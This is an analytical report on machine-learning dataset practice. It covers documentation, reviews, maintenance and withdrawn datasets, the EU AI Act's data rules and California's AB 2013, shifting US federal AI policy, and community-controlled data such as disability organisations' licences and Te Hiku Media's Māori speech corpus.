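Some staff now have performance targets that reward good documentation, which gives them a reason to take more care. But in the 2024 and 2025 studies that Deng and colleagues cite, these targets were for the continuous evaluation of models, and it isn't clear that people who document datasets get the same credit.

Practitioners in recent studies still complain that documentation turns into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of time and money. They also found that standards differed between teams and that nobody was clearly responsible for writing the documents. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies that found that documentation was inconsistent and incomplete, and that organisations gave little incentive to write it.

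A performance target could make box-ticking worse. If a manager counts completed datasheets, a vague answer such as "140 poor-quality recordings" earns as much credit as a careful one and takes less time to write. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their internal registry. This would stop people from skipping the form, but not from filling it with vague answers. A reviewer could discourage vague answers by checking two randomly chosen entries against the data.

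Academic researchers have a different reason to be vague. A dataset creator told Orr and Crawford that conference and journal reviewers cite the limitations an author admits as reasons to reject the paper. If this is common, a doctoral student who documents missing speakers could lose a publication. Conferences could help by telling reviewers not to penalise authors merely for disclosing a limitation.

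Many public datasets have little or no documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. In July 2022 the site hosted 6,758 datasets, and only 1,925 (28%) had a description page that wasn't empty. A 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, cited in *CroissantMiner*, found that people completed the responsible AI sections of these pages less than 2% of the time. Anyone can upload data to the site, including students and hobbyists, so these figures don't describe companies' internal records.

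Even completed documents can be hard to compare. *TEDI* (2025) points out that no global standard prescribes what dataset documentation must contain. If one team reports its speakers' ages and another doesn't, a reader can't tell whether the second team has a worse dataset or just used a different documentation form.

### Whether reviews and documents change datasets

There is very little evidence on whether internal reviews or datasheets change what a dataset contains. Controlled experiments are rare in research on industry practitioners, and nobody seems to have taken a set of similar dataset projects, given some of them a review and compared the results.

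In the closest experiment, which studied people who use datasets, Karen Boyd gave data scientists and engineers a dataset and an imaginary task and asked them to think aloud. According to Heger and colleagues' summary, those who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than those who didn't. Boyd's related dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), examines engineers' tendency to notice, analyse and act on the social effects of their work.

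This finding is a good reason to write datasheets, but it shows only that they help people notice problems. The participants weren't building the dataset, so they couldn't recruit anyone who was missing from it. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, which was presumably better than most of those Heger and colleagues collected. A reader who sees "140 poor-quality recordings" may be no more likely to ask about disabled speakers than one who sees nothing.

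Some checks have clearly changed a dataset, as when Sony removed suspicious images from its face benchmark. Abeba Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes an outside audit of Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures whose labels included offensive words. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew the whole dataset in response. The same work reports that 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, were potentially offensive, and that researchers planned to remove them.

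These cases show that a review can lead to large changes when someone who controls the dataset accepts its findings. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because reviews that change nothing are much less likely to be published. Tiny Images and ImageNet were also public, and fear of embarrassment may have pushed their makers to act. A company's internal reviewer usually can't apply that pressure.

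A company with many dataset projects could test whether earlier review helps by randomly assigning half of them to a review before recruitment and the rest to the usual review before launch. It would then compare how many people from each demographic group ended up in the datasets, how many workers received the promised pay and how long the projects took. The company would have to choose these measures in advance, because a count of completed reviews would not measure the data itself.

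### Who answers for a dataset after release

The dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed were ambivalent about their responsibility. Many passed it to lawyers before release and to users afterwards. A C4 creator recalled that nine people had worked on the larger project and "none of us was the dataset person". Google's lawyers wouldn't let the team publish the dataset, so the team published instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. Anyone who followed them had their own copy, which the team couldn't correct.

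A creator of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, said that once a dataset is released, its maker can no longer make decisions because the community owns it. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl, which provides copies of web pages, left users to work out what the law in their country allowed. He saw "no practical way to enforce our terms of use".

Other creators accepted that they had made the important choices themselves. One of C4's creators said that the project's constraints and goals had led the team to build something that felt "kind of bad and wrong in certain ways". Orr and Crawford describe a kind of distancing in which dataset creators see no way to take responsibility for a dataset's contents or uses.

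The creators have a point, since nobody can track every copy of a public dataset. But users can't be held responsible for choices they don't know about. If the makers of the speech dataset never disclose that they removed nearly all the recordings of four people, a company that trains a recogniser on it is unlikely to find out. It would be fairer to hold makers responsible for what they could have known and disclosed, and users responsible for checking that the data suits their purpose.

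These interviews, mostly with people outside companies, predate the rapid growth of chatbots. Newer studies suggest that responsibility has become even harder to trace. Deng and colleagues cite research in which practitioners who built on other companies' models had little insight into, or control over, how those companies had handled their data.

### Maintenance without money or a list of users

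Maintenance gets little money because it produces neither a paper nor a product. At the time of the interviews, Nagel was the only person at Common Crawl with the skills to collect and prepare its data. He had to choose tasks he could finish quickly, and he worked on improving future collections instead of repairing old ones. That was a sensible use of one person's time, but people still train models on the old collections.

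An unmaintained dataset can also split into several versions. Broken links are one cause, but datasets that people download directly can split too. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes how researchers used Iris, a small dataset popular for testing classification methods, for years before discovering that versions with different measurements were circulating. Numbered versions would let a team state exactly which data it used. For a dataset of links, the maintainer could also publish how many pictures from each region are still available.

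Professional archivists plan for such problems from the start. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) explains that archivists have written policies for deciding what to keep and set a schedule for reconsidering those decisions. When Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 25 machine-learning datasets by similar standards, they struggled to decide how much documentation to require from the creators. A dataset team could adopt an archivist's review schedule without taking on the rest of the archivist's work. The speech data team, which has promised maintenance until March 2028, could add that it will retire the dataset then unless someone funds further maintenance.

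A maintainer who finds a serious error has to tell the dataset's users, but may not know who they are. One creator told Orr and Crawford that people at Amazon used his public collection of product reviews, probably while they waited for official permission to use the company's own data. Such use may never appear in a publication. Registration gives the maintainer email addresses for people who download the dataset, but not for those who got the files from a colleague.

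### When a withdrawn dataset stays in use

Withdrawing a dataset may achieve little. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, in 2019, but *Automating Ambiguity* cites a later study which found that it was still available on file-sharing websites and in datasets derived from it. The same was true of DukeMTMC, a withdrawn collection of surveillance video. Months after the withdrawals, researchers had used these datasets hundreds of times in published papers.

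*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a count of 21 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. The paper's own search of GitHub for withdrawn datasets found no machine-learning system that used them. The results may differ because that search covered only the datasets' names, and a project can use the pictures without naming their source. Neither search could cover companies' private code, so the true number of projects may be well above 21.

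Makers often withdraw datasets without explaining why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* cites a review of six prominent withdrawals. The makers gave no reason for three of them: MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and HRT Transgender, a collection of transgender people's faces. A researcher who already has a copy can't tell from a dead link whether the makers withdrew the data to protect the people in it or stopped paying for storage. It is better to remove the files but keep the dataset's page online and state the reason there. Papers with Code, a website that catalogued research, put a notice against using Tiny Images on its page for the dataset.

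Even clear public notices may not reach training data. Scientific journals have a formal system for retracting papers, and *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested whether retractions affected peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models. The study searched for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and estimated that 12,229 of them, roughly a third, were in the collection. For 115 of a sample of 145 papers (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

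Someone who withdraws a voice recording has much less protection than this, because no journal publishes a notice and no index lists the withdrawal. The maintainer could publish a machine-readable list of withdrawn recordings, identified only by number. Companies could then check the list automatically before each training run and skip those files, but checking would be voluntary.

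## Meeting legal and government requirements

Datasheets and most internal reviews are voluntary, but the European Union and California now require companies to do some of the same work. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the data behind high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. The same Act makes developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013 places a similar duty on developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. In December 2026 the rules look like this:

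| | Article 10 | EU training-content summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop and sell them | Providers of general-purpose models | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies generative AI for public use in California |
| What they must do | Use sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | Publish a summary on an official template | Post a description of the training data on their website |
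| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
| Who enforces it | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | The AI Office | The law names nobody |
| What the company decides | Which groups to check and how many people are enough | How precisely to describe private data | How much detail to give |

### Data for high-risk systems

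The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers most steps in building a dataset. Providers must consider their design choices, the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, the labelling and cleaning, and their assumptions about what the data measures. They must look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a company that sells a hiring tool in Poland can't assume that American recordings are suitable.

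The article sets no minimum number of people, no error limit and no list of groups. A company may decide that 12 speakers over the age of 70 are enough, provided it can defend that decision to a regulator. The requirements mainly cover the composition of the data. They set no wage for data workers and leave consent to data protection law. A separate article requires providers and their suppliers of tools and services to agree in writing on the information the providers need to comply. This may help a client whose vendor won't reveal who labelled the data, if regulators treat labelling as such a service.

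European standards bodies are writing some of the missing detail. When a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft standard with methods for measuring representativeness, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists another, on managing bias, as still under development. *Standardised bias?*, an article about this process, questions whether standards bodies are able to do this work and whether they have the legitimacy to make decisions that affect fundamental rights. Engineers on a committee can reasonably standardise how to calculate a group's share of a dataset, but deciding how small a share is acceptable is partly political. Without a standard, though, each company makes that decision alone.

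Article 10 was due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said that the standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

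Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The grace period could discourage companies from improving their systems. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may hesitate to retrain it on more varied voices if its lawyers think the change would bring the tool under the new rules.

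National authorities will enforce most of these requirements. The AI Office takes over in many cases where the same company or corporate group made both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But companies that sell hiring tools assess their own compliance before launch, so a regulator may not see the data unless something goes wrong. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can get a company's documentation through the national authority. A rejected job applicant has no such right and would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

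### Permission to look for bias

Companies may need sensitive data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation to test for bias, but European law restricts its use. The omnibus added Article 4a, which allows companies to use it to find and correct bias under six conditions:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
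- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

An earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI. It already applies, so companies can use it to prepare for Article 10. Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations, such as chatbot developers, to look for bias.

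The permission also puts representation ahead of consent. Lawmakers classed bias detection as a substantial public interest, which is a ground for using sensitive data without each person's consent. According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text keeps the word "strictly", but companies will still have to work out what it means. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, asked how to standardise it while leading the group that drafts the data standard.

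Two of the conditions may hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard for a company to share sensitive data with an outside auditor or an intermediary, although regulators may treat a contractor that works under the company's instructions differently. The deletion rule protects people from misuse, but it may leave the company with no data for testing the next version. The company would then have to collect the information again and justify doing so.

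Article 4a removes one reason for a company's lawyers to refuse a request for demographic data, but they may still worry that the results will help somebody sue.

### What developers must publish

The EU's summary of training content covers the data used to train general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides what the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline" of public information. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the template drew on more than 430 consultation responses, and the summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

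This purpose shapes the template. Developers name large public datasets, identify their crawlers and list the website domains that supplied the most scraped content. A newspaper can use that list to check whether a developer copied its articles. Developers choose from broad ranges to report the amount of data, so Anthropic reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" rather than an exact figure. Developers can describe unpublicised private datasets in general terms. The template does not require them to report counts of people by age, ethnicity or disability, or the wages of the workers who labelled the data.

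Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty of general-purpose AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a summary is complete and truthful, but a developer can meet the duty with an accurate summary of a dataset that leaves out most of the world's languages.

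California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) in September 2024. California's *Civil Code section 3111* applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. Developers must update their documentation before they release a new system or a substantial modification. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that individuals and government agencies also count as developers, so a small team that substantially modifies someone else's model for the public may have to describe its data.

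AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or artificial data. Two companies could both report that their data contains personal information, even if one collected signed consent forms and the other copied ten million faces from the web. The law sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general law against unfair business practices, but that threat is less certain than a fine written into the Act.

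### Two meanings of bias in American policy

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10, and federal policy on what AI developers should fix has changed. In October 2022, the White House under Joe Biden published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles without legal force. Under one of them, protection from algorithmic discrimination, developers were to use representative data, make systems accessible to disabled people, and test for unequal results before and after release. The administration said it acted because automated systems were already doing harm. Some tools for patient care had proved unsafe or biased, and algorithms used in hiring and lending had reproduced existing inequalities.

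Biden followed this with an executive order in October 2023, and in 2024 his budget office told federal agencies to test for unfair disparities in AI that affected people's rights. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed his own, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His stated aim was to keep America ahead in AI by removing policies he considered barriers to innovation.

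In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal idea that a rule can be discriminatory if it treats everyone alike but harms one group much more than others. He argued that fear of liability pushed employers to consider race instead of merit. The order didn't repeal the underlying laws, and people can still bring some of these cases themselves. But it weakened one reason for an American company to check whether its hiring data disadvantages a group.

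*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) is the order that most directly affects government purchasing. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay to shut its system down. Trump argued that efforts to promote diversity had made models less accurate, citing one that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in pictures. Guidance from his budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors can meet much of this guidance by supplying documents, such as short descriptions of a model and its data.

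Another order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump argued might force models to give false answers. Goodwin had warned in June 2025 that a proposed federal moratorium would override California's AI laws, but the Senate dropped the proposal the following month. An executive order can't repeal AB 2013, but a lawsuit might overturn it.

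Biden's officials were worried about systems that make more mistakes about some people than about others, while Trump's orders on AI target answers adjusted to suit a political view. Showing a Viking as the wrong race is a real error, but preventing it doesn't require a less varied dataset. The purchasing order also doesn't stop a company from counting the accents in its recordings or measuring errors for each one, since a speech recogniser that gets Scottish customers' words wrong is inaccurate. Overcaution may be the bigger risk for dataset builders. Google reviewed its diversity programmes partly because it is a federal contractor, and a manager who hopes for government work might drop a bias test that no order forbids.

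### From a rule to a budget line

A law changes a dataset only if people inside the company turn it into specific tasks. Suppose an engineer at a company with a voice-based hiring tool wants €60,000 to record more older speakers, and the product manager has already refused twice. Then a company lawyer reads Article 10 and advises that "sufficiently representative" means the company must at least know the age, sex and country of the people in its data. Compliance staff respond by adding a mandatory check, called a control, that prevents anyone from starting to train a model until a named reviewer has approved a table of speakers by age, sex and country. The table shows only 12 people over seventy, so the reviewer refuses to sign. The product manager then approves the €60,000 because the product can't launch in Europe without the signature.

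The same rule could have achieved much less if the lawyer had left age off the list, if the control had required a table but not that anyone look at the numbers, or if the manager had spent the money on a consultant to explain why 12 was enough. Deng and colleagues report that many compliance staff and product managers said they felt unprepared to turn high-level goals into instructions an engineer could follow.

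In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners tried to win support for responsible AI work by presenting it to their leaders as a condition of doing business in regulated markets. This was especially effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments, whose warnings already attracted money and attention. In one 2025 study, German practitioners described formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions and attributed these requirements partly to regulation.

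Many of the reviewed papers describe companies that wrote policies, created roles or set aside resources because they expected regulation. European practitioners tended to know more about responsible AI, and often credited the EU's data protection law for this. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Deng and colleagues link this to the strength of existing privacy rules.

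This is good evidence that regulation helps people make their case, but the researchers didn't compare budgets before and after a law, and little of the evidence concerns data collection. The postponement of Article 10 from August 2026 to December 2027 allows a more direct test. If an approaching deadline leads companies to spend more on data, some will have delayed that spending when the date moved. Researchers with access to company accounts could check this by comparing teams that sell hiring tools in Europe with similar teams that don't.

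### Legal fear and empty compliance

Dataset builders without a legal department told Zhao and colleagues that they feared accidentally breaking privacy, labour and ownership laws. The one who consulted an intellectual property lawyer called finding out what the team could store "a big learning curve". Others collected only royalty-free or Creative Commons images to be safe. This protects a team from copyright claims, but it limits the dataset to images from places where people publish on those terms.

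Caution can also prevent a team from finding out who labelled its data. One builder wanted workers from varied backgrounds but noted that asking about parts of their personal lives might be illegal in some countries. The builder also said that American and European laws may not suit a South Asian country with a very different society. A team working in several countries may need legal advice in each one.

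Some of this fear may be unnecessary. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and most of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed worked at universities. But the exemption doesn't cover privacy or copyright law, and a company that later uses the data for a hiring tool will itself have to comply with Article 10. Zhao and colleagues recommend accessible guidance on the law, so that builders don't need to become legal experts. A page of worked examples from a regulator would probably help a doctoral student more than another set of principles.

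The same law may help one team get funding and lead another to drop a group of people from its dataset. A large company can pay someone to find out what the law allows, while a small team may treat anything uncertain as forbidden because it can't risk being wrong.

A legal department doesn't guarantee useful fairness work. Companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often required fairness testing without assigning skilled staff, and the testing remained improvised despite legal pressure.

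Deng and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. Employers responded to vague rules by creating personnel procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. Article 10 could have the same result, because companies have considerable freedom to decide which measures against bias are "appropriate". Deng and colleagues want regulators to make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A regulator could begin by asking who did the bias check, how many days they had, and what the company changed afterwards.

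### Taking a hiring tool through Article 10

Suppose a company sells a tool that transcribes applicants' recorded answers and recommends whom to invite for an interview. It trains the tool on recordings of 5,000 past applicants, with recruiters' decisions as the labels. Fifty of the applicants (1%, roughly the share among adults) stammer, but the company has never asked and doesn't know.

Half of the applicants who stammer are suitable for the job, and so are half of those who don't. The recruiters invited all 2,475 suitable applicants who don't stammer. They invited only 10 of the 25 suitable applicants who do, because they mistook hesitation for a lack of confidence. The tool learns to copy these decisions exactly.

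| Article 10 topic | What the company records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Recordings from past job applications | People who stammer and gave up when they learned they had to record themselves |
| Assumptions | An invitation shows that the applicant was suitable | Recruiters marked down hesitant speech |
| Representativeness | Age, sex and country match those of past applicants | Nobody counted people with speech disabilities |
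| Bias check | The tool agrees with recruiters equally often for women and men, and for every age group | Copying a recruiter's mistake counts as a correct answer |

The company can provide evidence on every topic, and the dataset contains the right proportion of people who stammer. Yet the tool rejects 15 of the 25 suitable applicants who stammer (60%), while its measured error rate is zero.

A careful regulator could object, because EU law bans disability discrimination in employment and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. The company arguably should have considered speech disabilities when it built a tool that judges people by their speech. But it assessed its own compliance, and it's possible that nobody outside the company will read the file until an applicant complains.

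The company needs better labels, because more recordings alone wouldn't solve the problem. If it added recordings of 500 people who stammer and used the same recruiters' decisions as labels, the tool would learn the same mistake from more examples. The company could ask trained assessors to judge written transcripts with the repetitions removed, then compare their decisions with the recruiters'.

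To do this it would have to find out who stammers, which is health information, so it would need to meet the conditions of Article 4a or get explicit consent. Under Article 4a it would have to explain why artificial data wouldn't be enough. It could argue that inserting repetitions into fluent recordings might show how the tool reacts to a stammer, but not how recruiters had treated real applicants. It should also recruit more people for testing, because setting aside a fifth of its recordings would give it only about ten people who stammer. Five of them would be suitable, so a single decision would change the group's error rate by 20 percentage points.

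## Sharing control with the communities in the data

Neither Article 10 nor California's AB 2013 requires a company to let the people in its data decide anything as a group. The maker of the hiring tool could complete its compliance file without speaking to anyone who stammers. An association of people who stammer would probably have warned it early about the recruiters' mistake, but the company would have had to act on the warning only if it had given the association enough control.

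### Five degrees of control

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who can refuse | What happens when members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company | Individuals can decline to take part, but nobody can stop the project | The company decides which opinions to follow |
| Paid joint labelling | The company picks the data, and community members help to write the categories | Members can turn down tasks, but the company can still use the data | The team discusses the item or keeps every label |
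| Advisory board | Usually the company, though members may add topics | Members can object or resign, but the company decides | The company hears both sides and chooses |
| Community veto | The company makes proposals | A body that the community has chosen | The body's voting rules settle it |
| Community ownership with licensing | The community | The community, which can turn away any user | The community's own rules settle it, and individuals may be able to withdraw their data |

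Suppose a company wants to add funeral songs to a speech dataset in a minority language, and a board of nine speakers votes five to four against. If the board only advises, the company can go ahead and cite the four votes in favour. If a simple majority can veto, the songs stay out. If a veto takes six votes, the company can add them. The community therefore needs a say in the voting rule as well as a vote. If the board never replies, a company subject only to a veto might treat silence as permission. If the community holds the recordings, however, the company gets nothing until someone agrees to share them.

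All five arrangements depend on people knowing what the company plans to do. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes participation as a ladder on which people need information before they can consent, and must be able to consent before they can have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. A board that learns about a dataset from a press release has been told too late to do either.

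Some practitioners would like to share more control. In a focus group that Cunningham and colleagues held in 2024, one researcher wanted users to label, correct and check data alongside the builders, which would give users more influence than most paid annotators have. A survey respondent suggested an advisory board to bring Indigenous ideas of health into medical language tools. About 84% of respondents thought it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in labelling. Google, Meta and Microsoft already have boards of outside experts, but Cunningham and colleagues say these rarely include people from the language communities that the technology serves worst.

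### How companies involve people now

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on involving people with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, surveyed 130 people who worked on AI, and interviewed ten of them.

Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving people outside the company as a way to shift decision-making power towards them. Only 11% of the practitioners said their team involved people to give agency to those the system affected. Far more said their team wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

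Companies mostly involved the people who might buy or use the product. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects. About 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% involved any of those people. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public.

The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which start after a team has made its main decisions. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's purpose together with the people it would affect, and eight said that outside involvement came mostly at later stages. By then, the team in a dataset project has already recruited the speakers and paid for the labels.

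The survey has weaknesses. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers had to take people's word that they worked on AI. The questions were also about whole systems rather than datasets. Still, these problems alone seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 28% and 4%.

### Why involvement comes late or not at all

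Practitioners most readily mention time and money as obstacles. Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groves and colleagues, in which even people chosen for their favourable view of public participation said that it took too much of both. Deadlines add to the problem because communities have their own procedures. A company can arrange a usability test in a week, but a community organisation's board may not meet to vote on outside projects for another two months.

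Problems of confidentiality are harder to solve with money. A company that asks a community about a dataset a year before launch reveals what it is planning. It can ask representatives to sign a confidentiality agreement, but then they can't discuss the plan with the people they represent. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the product secret and discuss the data openly, including who will appear in it, which categories will describe them and who will have access. This wouldn't work if the community's answer depended on what the product does.

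It is also often unclear who in the company may invite people or make them promises. When asked who decides whom to involve, 44% of the practitioners named the developers, 35% senior executives, 35% the legal team and 14% someone responsible for ethics. An engineer who invites a community group usually can't guarantee that the product manager will follow its advice.

Some managers may prefer not to consult outsiders. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group and said that management responded only to the prospect of bad press. Giving communities a veto might help in a company like that, but a bigger budget for participation wouldn't help much.

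### Three disability organisations write their own terms

For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. AI image generators often portray disabled people badly, so each organisation was assembling 400 labelled photographs that showed its members as they wanted to be seen. Each organisation received payment for its time under a contract. Three of the five researchers worked at Microsoft Research.

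In the first phase, the researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes on how the organisation made decisions and handled conflict. In the second phase, the three leads attended a 90-minute online class on copyright and data licences. Each lead then spent an hour with a researcher, using a worksheet to build a licence from separate parts: credit, permitted uses, banned uses, the terms for adapted versions, and a statement of values.

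Past trouble shaped the interviewed organisations' attitudes to sharing data. At a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments, an outside contractor had once contacted children's families directly, which confused the parents. The organisation now requires all its members to learn about the rights of children and disabled people. Another organisation, for people with dwarfism, had publicly supported Black Lives Matter. Some members objected, others filed complaints about them, and five years later a few members were only just returning from probation. Its leaders have become wary of raising divisive subjects, including the use of members' data for AI.

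The three leads wrote quite different licences:

| Organisation | Main uses allowed | Main uses banned |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training and better accessibility | Altering the images, surveillance, pornography and defamation |
| Second organisation | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Surveillance, discriminatory profiling, stigmatising content and attempts to identify people |
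| Organisation for people with dwarfism | Fair representation of disability | Media, for-profit companies, and any use in pharmaceuticals or entertainment |

The last of these bans reflects a long history of circus acts and of companies that wanted to use the organisation's material to market treatments for dwarfism. The organisation's licence says that members "do not wish to be altered or changed".

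The bans also have drawbacks. For-profit companies build many of the best-known image generators, so a licence that excludes them may keep the photographs out of the systems that portray people with dwarfism badly. The organisation could make exceptions, but it would then have to judge each company's request.

There is also a legal problem, because all three leads built on CC BY-SA, a standard licence that lets anyone alter the material and use it commercially if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The Kenyan organisation wanted to forbid alteration, and the organisation for people with dwarfism wanted to forbid commercial use, but a company could argue that the standard text gave it permission. Creative Commons, which publishes the licence, has standard clauses against commercial use and adapted versions, but the worksheet offered only CC BY-SA and a licence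 with no restrictions as starting points. The researchers had also asked the organisations to publish the finished data openly, so the leads were choosing terms for a release they had not proposed.

The leads worried most about enforcement. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence can't guarantee good behaviour. They want websites that host datasets to guide communities through writing a licence, teach them what the terms mean, record who downloads the data and let communities request its removal. The researchers didn't track the licences after the sessions, so we don't know whether anyone has obeyed them or whether the photographs have improved an image generator.

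### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further by holding its own data and building its own models. It began in 1990 and belongs to five tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes how a 2013 meeting of elders and other native speakers led it towards digital technology. The broadcaster's archive of radio interviews later became training data for a speech recogniser.

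Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and calls its terms of use the Kaitiakitanga Licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. Māori custom governs how people may use the data, and any benefit must return to the community the data came from. Te Hiku doesn't release the data openly, and considers requests for access under the same customs. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, so open release would mainly help outsiders.

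Developers who want to use Te Hiku's language tools through its programming interface must sign a binding agreement. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language collections. The signature gives Te Hiku a named party to hold responsible, which a licence attached to a free download may not. But New Zealand's privacy law doesn't recognise collective rights, and the agreement doesn't bind a company that copies Māori speech from elsewhere on the web without signing it.

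The community's trust has helped Te Hiku obtain data quickly. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that it collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the recogniser gets wrong) fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku measured this on its own test set and also changed the type of model, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of community control. The results do show that a community can keep control and still build a useful recogniser.

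Te Hiku used its control to delay the launch of a new model, even though the model made fewer errors overall than the old one. Speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new model misspelled their words. It wrote "whakamua", which means "forward", as "haka mua", which makes no sense. Te Hiku's language specialists would not accept this, so the model stayed out of use. They were willing to tolerate another new fault, a confusion between two tense markers, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

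The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had weakened the link between the "h" sound and the "wh" spelling. It added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the overall error rate further. A team judged only on its average error could have launched the earlier model without noticing its errors on local speech. The people who refused to launch it were employees of a community-owned organisation, so they could stop the launch without a vote of the tribes.

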